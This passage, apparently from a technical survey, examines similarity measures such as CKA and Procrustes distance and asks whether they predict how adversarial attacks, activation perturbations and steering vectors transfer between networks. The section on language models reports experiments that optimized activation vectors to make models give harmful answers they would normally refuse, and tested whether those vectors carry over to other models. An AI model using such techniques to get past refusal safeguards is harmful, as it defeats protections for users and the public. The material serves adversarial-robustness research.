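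Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations doesn't change these dot products, and if all the activations are multiplied by the same number, that number cancels out in the denominator. None of these three operations changes the score. In the earlier example, one layer computes $u$ and $v$, and the other computes $u+v$ and $u-v$. The second layer is a rotated, reflected and uniformly enlarged copy of the first, so linear CKA between them is exactly 1. Even a perfect score is therefore no evidence that individual units match.

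Stretching one direction more than the others does change the score. To see how, split each layer's activations into principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary, ordered from most variance to least. Let $\lambda_i$ be the amount of variance along component $i$ of the first layer, and $u_i$ the unit-length vector that records where each image lies along it. With primes for the second layer, Kornblith and colleagues' formula becomes

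$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i \lambda'_j \langle u_i, u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}.$$

Every pair of components contributes its squared correlation, weighted by the product of the two variances. Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large components.

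One test of linear CKA used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The question for each layer was whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, and 45.4% with the best method other than CKA, which predicts one layer's units from the other's by linear regression. The test only ranks layers by similarity, so the closest match may not be very similar. The directions that two networks shared were mainly those with the largest variance. The last layer before the output had about ten shared directions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Two networks trained on the same ten labels would probably share that much whatever else they had learned.

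### Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. After subtracting the column means, divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, and add columns of zeros if one layer has fewer units. The distance is then

$$d(R, R') = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \|RQ - R'\|_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\|R^{\top}R'\|_*},$$

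where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The squared distance runs from 0 for layers that match perfectly to 2 for layers that have nothing in common. Like linear CKA, it ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

Nearest-neighbour overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, uses only the images closest to each image. Let $\mathcal{N}_i^k(R)$ be the $k$ images whose representations are nearest to that of image $i$. The overlap is

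$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_i^k(R) \cap \mathcal{N}_i^k(R')|}{|\mathcal{N}_i^k(R) \cup \mathcal{N}_i^k(R')|}.$$

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) uses ten neighbours and measures closeness by the angle between representations. If the two networks share five of an image's ten neighbours, the image scores 5/15, or one third.

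Linear CKA and Procrustes distance are global measures, because every image affects the score and images far from the average affect it most. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. If two networks placed ten classes in the same broad layout but arranged the images within each class differently, they would have high global similarity but low nearest-neighbour overlap.

CKA becomes more local with an RBF kernel instead of a linear one. The RBF kernel is $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two images' representations. When $\sigma$ is small, it is close to zero for all but nearby images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, but a local version with $\sigma = 0.2$ needed 30,000. Local scores capture finer detail, so they depend more on which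 images the researchers choose.

### Two worked examples

Suppose two networks each have a layer of ten uncorrelated units. One unit in each network computes the same feature, with a variance of 100 across the images. The other nine have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the networks. Only the shared feature contributes to the numerator, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 9}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 9}} = \frac{10000}{10009} \approx 0.999.$$

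The CKA score is almost perfect even though nine of the ten features differ. If the first network's later layers rely on those nine, an attack that works through them may have no effect on the second network. The squared Procrustes distance is $2 - 2 \times 100/109 \approx 0.17$, small but clearly above zero, because it weights the shared feature by its variance, while CKA weights it by the variance squared. Nearest-neighbour overlap would be low because, among 10,000 images, hundreds have nearly the same value of the shared feature, and the nine unrelated features determine which of these are closest.

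In the second example, two networks compute the same function from the same ten uncorrelated features. In the first network, each feature has a variance of 1. The second network scales one feature up tenfold, which gives it a variance of 100, and scales the weight that reads it out down tenfold. Now

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10^2 + 9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 9}} = \frac{109}{316.4} \approx 0.34.$$

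The squared Procrustes distance is about 0.85. Yet the two networks give the same output for every possible image, so every attack on the input transfers in full.

The score can fall further. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives an example in which two networks represent the same two features, with variances $M$ and 1 in one network and 1 and $M$ in the other. One representation linearly predicts the other, but their linear CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, which approaches 0 as $M$ grows. With $M = 100$, CKA is 0.02.

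These examples work because CKA on clean images weights each direction by its variance. A direction's usefulness to an attacker depends instead on how far a permitted pixel change can shift the activations along it and how strongly the later layers respond to that shift. An attack may therefore use directions that vary little across clean images and so barely affect the CKA score.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare a network's activations on clean images with its activations on attacked versions of them. In ordinarily trained networks, the score stayed high through as much as the first third of the layers, then fell nearly to zero by the last. Two networks that arrange clean images alike may therefore arrange attacked ones very differently. The perturbation must be present in the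 early layers despite their high scores, because it passes through them to disrupt the later ones. It must be either too small there to lower the score or in directions that count too little toward the score.

CKA also has the same weakness as the earlier unit-by-unit correlations, which could not distinguish a fur detector from a dog-body detector on ordinary photographs. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich address this problem with specially constructed images.

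### Failures in trained networks

The worked examples are artificial, but researchers have found both kinds of error in trained networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found something close to the first example in BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one after another, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative. They counted the damage as detectable by a measure once the reduced layer was further from the original, on that measure, than the same layer of a BERT trained from different starting weights was.

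| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier began at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%, so linear CKA missed the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted CCA, which finds the weighted sums of units that correlate best between two layers, detected the damage much sooner, but it has the opposite fault of being too sensitive. It rated the seventh layers of two BERTs with different starting weights as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

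Ding and colleagues also trained 100 small image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and tested whether networks with less similar representations differed more in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Neither similarity measure predicted these differences well. The rank correlation, averaged over layers and 19 types of corruption, was 0.04 for linear CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance. Corruption is not an attack, but it also tests networks on images unlike those used to measure similarity.

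#### A few images can determine the score

In networks that are large for the amount of training data, long runs of consecutive layers have very high CKA with one another but low CKA with the layers of a copy trained from another random seed. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this to a small group of images with unusually large activations. The group differed between networks; the images had blue backgrounds in one and white backgrounds in another. Because these images account for most of the variance, CKA mostly compares how the layers represent them.

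When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs of a ResNet-164. In one run, removing 1% was enough. Two networks may therefore get a low similarity score mainly because they represent a few backgrounds differently.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how large this kind of effect can be. Take a layer's representations of a set of images, leave a fraction $\rho$ of them where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered representations approaches

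$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $x$ is an image's original representation with the overall mean subtracted, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of $x$ over the images left unchanged. The last factor contains the effective dimension, an estimate of how many directions the activations vary along.

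Since CKA subtracts the mean, moving every image but one is equivalent to moving that one image in the opposite direction. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 100, and an outlier whose original representation had typical length, CKA between the original and shifted representations approaches about 0.001 as the shift grows. The other 9,999 images still keep their positions relative to one another. The shift doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement.

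In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the representation of a single image had to move very far to lower CKA, but moving a whole class was much more effective. When Davari and colleagues shifted one class without crossing the boundaries between classes, CKA between the original and shifted representations soon fell to about zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

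They also retrained a network to give chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they raised all the scores, and 85.4% after they lowered them all. In the high-score version, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, although the training objective didn't specify how to raise the scores. These results are strong evidence that CKA can change with little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. But that accuracy was the main check on the network's behaviour, so the original and retrained versions might still respond differently to attacks.

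#### High scores between unrelated networks

The score can also be too high. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues created two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, linear CKA between their first layers was 0.99. The score was lower, at 0.95, between the trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10, although those two should have much more in common than the random networks.

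Cui and colleagues attribute this to the images. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of any network, even a random one. To correct for this, they compute a third $N \times N$ matrix from the raw pixels, find the multiple of it that best fits each network's matrix, and subtract that multiple from the network's matrix. They then remove any negative eigenvalues and calculate CKA from what is left. The correction reduced the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher.

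In a larger test, Cui and colleagues paired networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. The correction raised the share from 24% to 50%, averaged over the blocks of a ResNet-18. All of the improvement was in the early blocks. After the fourth block, no trained pair scored clearly higher than the random pairs, with or without the correction. The correction also assumes that pixel similarity adds linearly to the similarity of activations, which is less plausible in deeper layers. It may therefore help least at the depths where feature disruption attacks transfer best.

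Using too few images also biases the score upward. If two layers each have $D$ units whose activations are independent random noise, their standard CKA score on $N$ images is roughly $D/(N+D)$. Two such layers with 1,000 units each would score about 0.5 on 1,000 images and 0.98 on 20 images, despite having nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version of CKA that removes this effect and can take values from −1 to 1. Convolutional layers often have tens of thousands of activations per image, so the bias can be large unless researchers use the debiased score or very many images.

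Davari and colleagues also found that the early layers of a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, though their filters looked very different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the networks and layers compared. A score between two trained networks is hard to interpret without the corresponding score for untrained ones.

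### Does another measure do better?

Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and stating what kind of similarity each one captures. They don't recommend abandoning linear CKA, since the shifts that make it misleading may never arise in many studies. Recent benchmarks support using several measures, because no single one has proved best.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these benchmarks. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in their accuracy or predictions. Three others group networks by a known difference, such as the share of random labels in their training data, and check whether a measure rates networks in the same group as more alike than networks in different groups. The last test checks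 whether a measure rates neighbouring layers as more alike than distant ones. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which researchers use much less often, ranked best overall for images.

One of these tests examines whether the measures can detect differences in the features networks use. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the correct label, and varied how reliable the clues were so that some networks came to depend on them more than others. For ResNet-18 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, linear CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap all separated the groups of networks perfectly. For BERT networks, they scored 0.38, 0.43 and 0.64 respectively, where 1 is perfect. So these measures can detect a large difference in the features that image classifiers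 use, at least when experimenters have deliberately created it.

The similarity measures were much worse at tracking small differences in behaviour. Among ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the rank correlation between how much their representations differed and how much their predictions differed was 0.30 for linear CKA, 0.24 for Procrustes distance and 0.36 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

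Similarity measures can seem to agree and still give different answers. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that measures which preserve the geometry of a layer, such as linear CKA and Procrustes distance, distinguish families of models better than those based on canonical correlation, which allow almost any linear map between layers. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied linear CKA, Procrustes distance and a related method to 27 representations and obtained similar rankings overall, but much of that agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and the controls. Without the controls, agreement fell markedly, and linear CKA changed the order of the trained models most.

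The comparisons that matter for transfer are between trained models, and their conclusions can depend on the choice of measure. The ReSi results also do not cover the conditions under which feature disruption attacks operate. Only the test of layer order uses layers other than the final hidden layer, and none of the six tests involves an adversarial perturbation.

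## What happens when a perturbation is added to the activations themselves

Similarity measures such as linear CKA use activations from unaltered images. Another way to compare two layers is to add a vector directly to the activations in one network, leaving the image unchanged, and see whether the same vector has the same effect in the other. This vector is called an activation perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that activation perturbations seldom transfer between independently trained networks, even when attacks on the input do. But they also proved that the same failure occurs between two networks that compute the same function and hold the same information in the chosen layer, so failed transfer is not evidence that two networks have different features.

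### The same function in different coordinates

The proof uses a simplified source model with one output. Let $h(x)$ be its representation of an image $x$ at the chosen layer, a vector of $H$ numbers. After that layer, the model only takes a weighted sum, with weights $w$:

$$f_s(x) = w \cdot h(x).$$

Now choose any invertible $H \times H$ matrix $Q$ and build a target model whose activations are $Q^{-1}h(x)$ and whose weights are $Q^{\top}w$. The two matrices cancel:

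$$f_t(x) = (Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}h(x)) = w \cdot h(x) = f_s(x).$$

This holds for every image, including an attacked image $x+\delta$. An input attack therefore changes both outputs by the same amount and transfers perfectly for any $Q$.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector $z$ to the activations. The source model's output changes by $w \cdot z$, but the target model's changes by $(Q^{\top}w) \cdot z = w \cdot (Qz)$. The effect is equal only if

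$$w \cdot (Qz) = w \cdot z.$$

This holds for every $z$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, which means both models apply the same weights to the layer. Most invertible matrices don't meet this condition.

In the earlier example, both layers contain $u$ and $v$, but one computes them directly and the other computes $u+v$ and $u-v$. Adding the same perturbation to both layers' activations can therefore change the two networks' outputs by different amounts. Suppose both networks output $u$. The source model has weights $(1, 0)$, and the target model has weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, since half the sum of $u+v$ and $u-v$ is $u$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activations raises the source model's output by 1 and the target model's by ½. Adding $(0, 1)$ raises the target model's output by ½ but doesn't change the source model's.

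### How much of the effect survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then take $Q$ to be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, with every orientation equally likely. The attacker may add a vector of length at most $b$. The best choice for the source model points along its weights, $z = b\,w/\|w\|$, and changes the output by $b\|w\|$. The same vector changes the target model's output by $b\,w\cdot(Qw)/\|w\|$. The transfer ratio is the second effect divided by the first:

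$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The budget $b$ cancels, so a larger perturbation doesn't improve the ratio.

A random rotation makes $Qw$ equally likely to point in any direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in $H$ dimensions. Its mean is zero, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same expected value. Hence

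$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{1}{H}, \qquad \mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

To bound the chance of a large ratio, generate the random unit vector by drawing $H$ independent standard normal numbers and dividing by their overall length. Then $R = Z/\sqrt{Z^2 + S}$, where $Z$ is one of the numbers and $S$ is the sum of the squares of the others. For $|R|$ to reach $t$, $Z^2$ must be at least $S\,t^2/(1-t^2)$. For a fixed $S$, the probability of this is at most $2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{t^2 S}{2(1-t^2)}\big)$, by the standard bound on the tails of a normal distribution. Averaging over $S$ gives

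$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2(1-t^2)^{(H-1)/2} \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.$$

The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has $H = 512$ units. At that width, the standard deviation of $R$ is 0.044 and its average absolute value is about 0.035, so the target model typically receives 3 to 4% of the effect. The probability that $|R|$ is 0.2 or more is below 0.0001. The perturbation works no better than a random vector of the same length, and half the time $R$ is negative and the output moves the wrong way.

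The size of the effect falls as $1/\sqrt{H}$ by Gupta and colleagues' formula, although they describe it as falling exponentially with $H$. Only the probability of exceeding a fixed ratio falls exponentially.

These two layers differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect the similarity measures, so linear CKA between them is exactly 1, the Procrustes distance is 0 and the nearest-neighbour overlap is 1. Every direction in one layer has an exact counterpart in the other, but an activation perturbation still almost always fails to transfer.

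### Translating the perturbation

The perturbation fails because it is written in the source model's coordinates. If the attacker adds $Q^{-1}z$ to the target model's activations instead of $z$, the output changes by

$$(Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}z) = w \cdot z,$$

which is the full original effect. In the small example, $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, and the target model's output rises by 1, as it should. So the informative question is whether a perturbation works after translation.

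An attack on the input does not have to be converted between the two models' coordinates, because each network computes its own activations from the altered image. If the attack shifts the source model's activations by $h(x+\delta) - h(x)$, it shifts the target model's by $Q^{-1}\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)$. When $Q$ is a rotation, the two shifts have the same length, so a feature disruption attack that moves the source model's representation as far as possible moves the target model's equally far. If $Q$ stretches some directions, the lengths can differ, and the image that disrupts one layer most may not disrupt the other most, but the attack still has the same effect on both models' outputs.

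Gupta and colleagues' proof about activation perturbations gives no reason to expect feature disruption attacks to fail, because feature disruption attacks change the pixels. They call activation perturbations "representation-space attacks", a name that could easily suggest feature disruption attacks.

### Ten copies of an image classifier

To test their account, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them to a chosen class. They built each perturbation using one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on the others. Some perturbations changed the pixels, and others changed the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

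Pixel perturbations succeeded about as often on the target models as on the source models, or slightly less often. Activation perturbations could be just as successful on the source models but transferred little or not at all, apart from occasional partial successes at layer 1. Neither a larger perturbation nor more source models improved transfer. The random-rotation model predicts that adding source models won't help, because an attacker can't learn anything about a new network's coordinates from those of other networks.

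The result was almost inevitable, however, because nothing makes networks with different random starting weights put matching units in the same positions. Even if all ten ResNet-18s had learned identical units, an untranslated perturbation would have changed the wrong ones. The experiment confirms that the coordinates differ, but it can't show whether the networks share features.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that transfer occasionally worked at layer 1 because representations have diverged less there. The 2015 convergent-learning study found the best matches between units in the first layer, but only after its researchers searched for each unit's counterpart. Such matches don't help a perturbation transfer when it is applied without that search.

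Trained networks may also differ less randomly than the proof assumes. ResNets set negative activations to zero, and most rotations would produce negative values, so two ResNets are more likely to differ by a reordering of their units. If the units were identical but in random order, the average transfer ratio would be the square of the mean weight in $w$ divided by the mean squared weight. This is zero only if the positive and negative weights cancel out. If the mean weight were half the root-mean-square weight, a quarter of the effect would transfer on average. Convolutional layers also keep the layout of the image, so a perturbation concentrated in one part of the image affects the same part in every network, even if the channels are in a different order. Either effect could produce some transfer without the features being any more alike at layer 1.

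### Language models and vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues also tested eight language models in three groups, matched by layer width. They optimized vectors that made one model give harmful answers it would normally refuse, then added the same vectors to the activations of the other models in its group. The vectors almost always failed on models trained by other developers.

A repeat of the test used 13 closely related models: one Llama 3 model with about 3 billion parameters and versions of it saved during further training on three datasets. The vectors transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the target model as on the source model.

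To explain the contrast, the researchers gave 100 passages of web text to both models in each pair and compared their representations at a given layer. They used CKA and the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same passage.

| Pair of models | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Transfer of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistent |
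| Independently developed | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost none |

Cosine similarity compares the vectors unit by unit, so it falls when one of them is rotated, whereas CKA stays the same. Given the proof, one would therefore expect a cosine near zero and a CKA of 0.99 from two models with the same geometry in different coordinates.

But the high CKA scores for independent models are weak evidence that their geometry is the same. With 4,096 units and only 100 inputs, even unrelated noise would score about 0.98 by the approximation in the previous section. Gupta and colleagues' formula also doesn't subtract each unit's mean, so a large average activation in both models could raise the score further. The 13 related models started with the same weights, so their agreement can't show that independently trained networks learn the same features.

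The research began with a puzzle about vision-language models, which take both text and images. In the ones studied here, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer image attacks between vision-language models, but Gupta and colleagues found that text attacks could transfer. They built each text attack on two of 16 models and tested it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the target model.

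The researchers then compared how the models represented 100 CIFAR-10 images. Just after the projector, no pair of models had similar representations by cosine similarity. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had become highly similar. When the researchers optimized a perturbation just after the projector, using only the language model that followed, it did transfer. Since some of the models share a pretrained language model, this may be another instance of the fine-tuning result.

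Gupta and colleagues conclude that images act on these models like activation perturbations, and that differences between projectors stop image attacks from transferring. The analogy is doubtful because an image is an input. By their own proof, an image attack would transfer perfectly between two models that differed only in the coordinates used after the projector, provided each language model was adapted to its own coordinates. If image attacks don't transfer, the models must compute different functions of the altered images, which a change of coordinates can't explain.

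The researchers acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. They also note that the attacks on language models varied greatly in strength between random seeds, that they tested only vision-language models with a separate projector, and that neither similarity score has been shown to be enough to predict transfer. They present aligned geometry as one condition that allows transfer and leave open whether there are others.

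### Carrying steering vectors through a learned map

For trained networks, nobody knows $Q$, or whether a single matrix relates the two layers. Researchers can estimate such a matrix by running the same inputs through both models and fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. They can then use the map to translate a perturbation and compare its effect with that of a vector made for the target model. Most experiments of this kind use steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to make a concept or behaviour more likely.

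*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports an early success in transferring steering vectors between models. It maps one model to another using the vectors that each model uses to score possible output words. Steering vectors translated this way from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also uses small models to steer large ones, but learns the map from their hidden activations.

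Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, got more uneven results. They computed vectors that make a Gemma 2 model answer in a chosen European language and transferred them between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the target model's own, while for others it hardly worked. It tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following general formatting instructions transferred less well. This was an easier test than transferring vectors between models from independent developers, because both models came from the same family.

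Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 neutral texts. The fitting used no information about the concepts they would later test. They then used the maps to transfer steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment, as well as probes, which are weighted sums of activations that detect whether a concept is present.

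Perturbations and probes need different translations, as the proof suggests. A perturbation is a change in the activations, so it changes coordinates as the activations do, by $Q^{-1}$. A probe is a set of weights, so it changes as $w$ does, by $Q^{\top}$. The two matrices are equal if $Q$ is a rotation but not in general. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used the map from source to target for steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map for probes.

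The translated steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. The researchers compared the vectors at strengths that equally disturbed the target model's predictions on neutral text, so greater overall disruption can't explain the successes. Translated probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, and did better than steering in 11 of the 12 cases. The probes' scores were near their maximum, however, which makes that gap less clear. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65 to 79% and did better in nine of the 12 cases.

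Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts used for the concepts. A fitted map is least reliable along directions in which the data vary little, and adversarial attacks may use those directions. A translated attack could therefore fail because the map is poor, even if both networks have the feature the attack exploits.

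#### Testing whether a rotation is enough

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used a more restricted map, a rotation. For every word, they estimated the vector at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They then fitted the rotation to match one model's word vectors to another's. A rotation can't stretch or shear the layer, so a successful match is stronger evidence of shared geometry than one made with an arbitrary linear map.

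For language models, they fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stems with the first set. Adding the vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so they examined each vector's side effects on other words. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they measured how well the side effects of the translated vector correlated with those of the target model's own vector across 2,499 other words.

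They also paired language models with 19 vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs without any text. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. They measured how much the model's score for the intended class or word rose relative to the alternatives, in natural-logarithm units. Finally, they transferred vectors from language models into the text-processing part of SDXL, an image generator, and counted how often it drew the new object.

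| Transfer | Outcome | Rotation | Best linear map | Target model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to language model, middle layer | correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 by definition |
| Language model to vision transformer | rise in relative score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Vision transformer to language model | rise in relative score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |
| Language model to SDXL | new object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |

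Shuffling the words before fitting the rotation almost eliminated the effects, so the result depends on matching the right words, not merely on adding a large vector. In the language-model test, the rotation recovered 92% of the best linear map's correlation.

Part of that agreement doesn't depend on the middle layers, since a linear map between the models' output word vectors alone gave a correlation of 0.68. Translation between text and vision is much less complete. The rotated vectors had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and about two thirds of the rise in score also appeared for closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The models seem to share broad categories more than the finer distinctions within them.

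Unlike the failed image attacks on vision-language models, a perturbation added to activations succeeded in one experiment. Murphy and Brostow took vectors from language models trained only on text, rotated them, and added them to the image representations in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The model then named the new object instead of the one in the photograph in 91% of tests, compared with 99% for its own vectors. An activation perturbation can thus transfer even into the visual part of an independently trained model once it has been rotated. However, these vectors were derived from how the layer affects the model's answers. Activations taken directly from the image part and matched through the same 512 captioned words steered the model only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for the vectors based on its answers.

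Murphy and Brostow also explain why rotations are special in these models. The models' layers normalize activations before using them, essentially by dividing them by their length. A rotation preserves length, so if it is applied to all the activations, the weights that follow can undo it exactly. Uniform scaling is harmless too, but the weights generally can't undo a stretch along only some directions, because it changes the lengths unevenly. The angles between word vectors within one model are therefore a real property of the function it computes. This doesn't explain why two independently trained models should have similar angles, which Murphy and Brostow conjecture is because the models learn the same relations in the world.

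### Joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching translates the whole representation instead of a single vector. A researcher takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple map $T$ between them:

$$\text{output} = f_t^{\text{late}}\big(T(h_s(x))\big).$$

Here $h_s(x)$ is the representation from the source model and $f_t^{\text{late}}$ is the target model's remaining layers. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the target model alone, $T$ has made the source model's activations usable by those layers. The stitching penalty is the increase in error relative to the target model alone.

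Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights, then used a simple map to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of another (*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*). This reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, while using an untrained network for the early layers caused a large drop, especially when it replaced many layers. Their networks included ResNet-18s, so copies of the same architecture trained on the same data can exchange whole representations through a simple map, even though untranslated perturbations don't transfer between them.

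Stitching can also succeed where linear CKA is low. Bansal and colleagues stitched a network trained with labels to one whose representation was learned without them, and the penalty was at most 3%. CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. The researchers argue that stitching is better at ignoring activations that don't matter for the task. Stitching also tolerates stretched directions, which lower CKA.

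But the trained map can do more than translate. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the map produces activations that differ from those the later layers normally receive but happen to give the right answers.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, demonstrated the problem using coloured handwritten digits. One network had learned to classify by the digit's shape and another by the background colour. Stitching the colour network into the shape network still caused no loss of accuracy at any layer. Smith et al. also replaced the early layers with random noise, arranged in a separate cluster for each class. When they fed this noise into a network trained on ImageNet, the network reached 100% accuracy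 at the three latest positions tested, compared with 76% on real ImageNet photographs.

The map does this by sending each cluster to activations that the later layers assign to the correct class. It only needs the classes to be well separated, and any property of the input can separate them. Smith and colleagues add that failed stitching is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good map.

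One remedy is direct matching, which trains the map $T$ to reproduce the target model's own activations for the same image instead of training it on correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts the two methods. The maps for steering vectors described above were also trained to match activations or word vectors, not to produce a desired answer. But direct matching doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class and stitched it to an ordinary network. In the deep layers, every standard method they tried, including direct matching, rated the two networks as highly similar.

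They therefore changed the images used to train the map. Starting from random noise, they optimized a new image until the source model represented it almost exactly as it represented a real photograph. If the target model depends on the same properties of the image, it should also treat the two alike. Otherwise, its response to the new image will be unrelated to its response to the photograph, and the map can't learn a useful match. With these images, similarity between the pixel-dependent network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance level as more layers came from the pixel-dependent network. Ordinary networks that differed only in their random seeds remained more similar than this pair, but less similar than a network stitched to itself.

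In these images, the pixels change enormously while the source model's activations barely change, which is nearly the reverse of a feature disruption attack. Both kinds of image differ from ordinary photographs, where different cues normally occur together. Athanasiadis and colleagues caution that no independent measure of the true similarity exists to check their method against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

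## Does measured similarity predict transfer between image classifiers?

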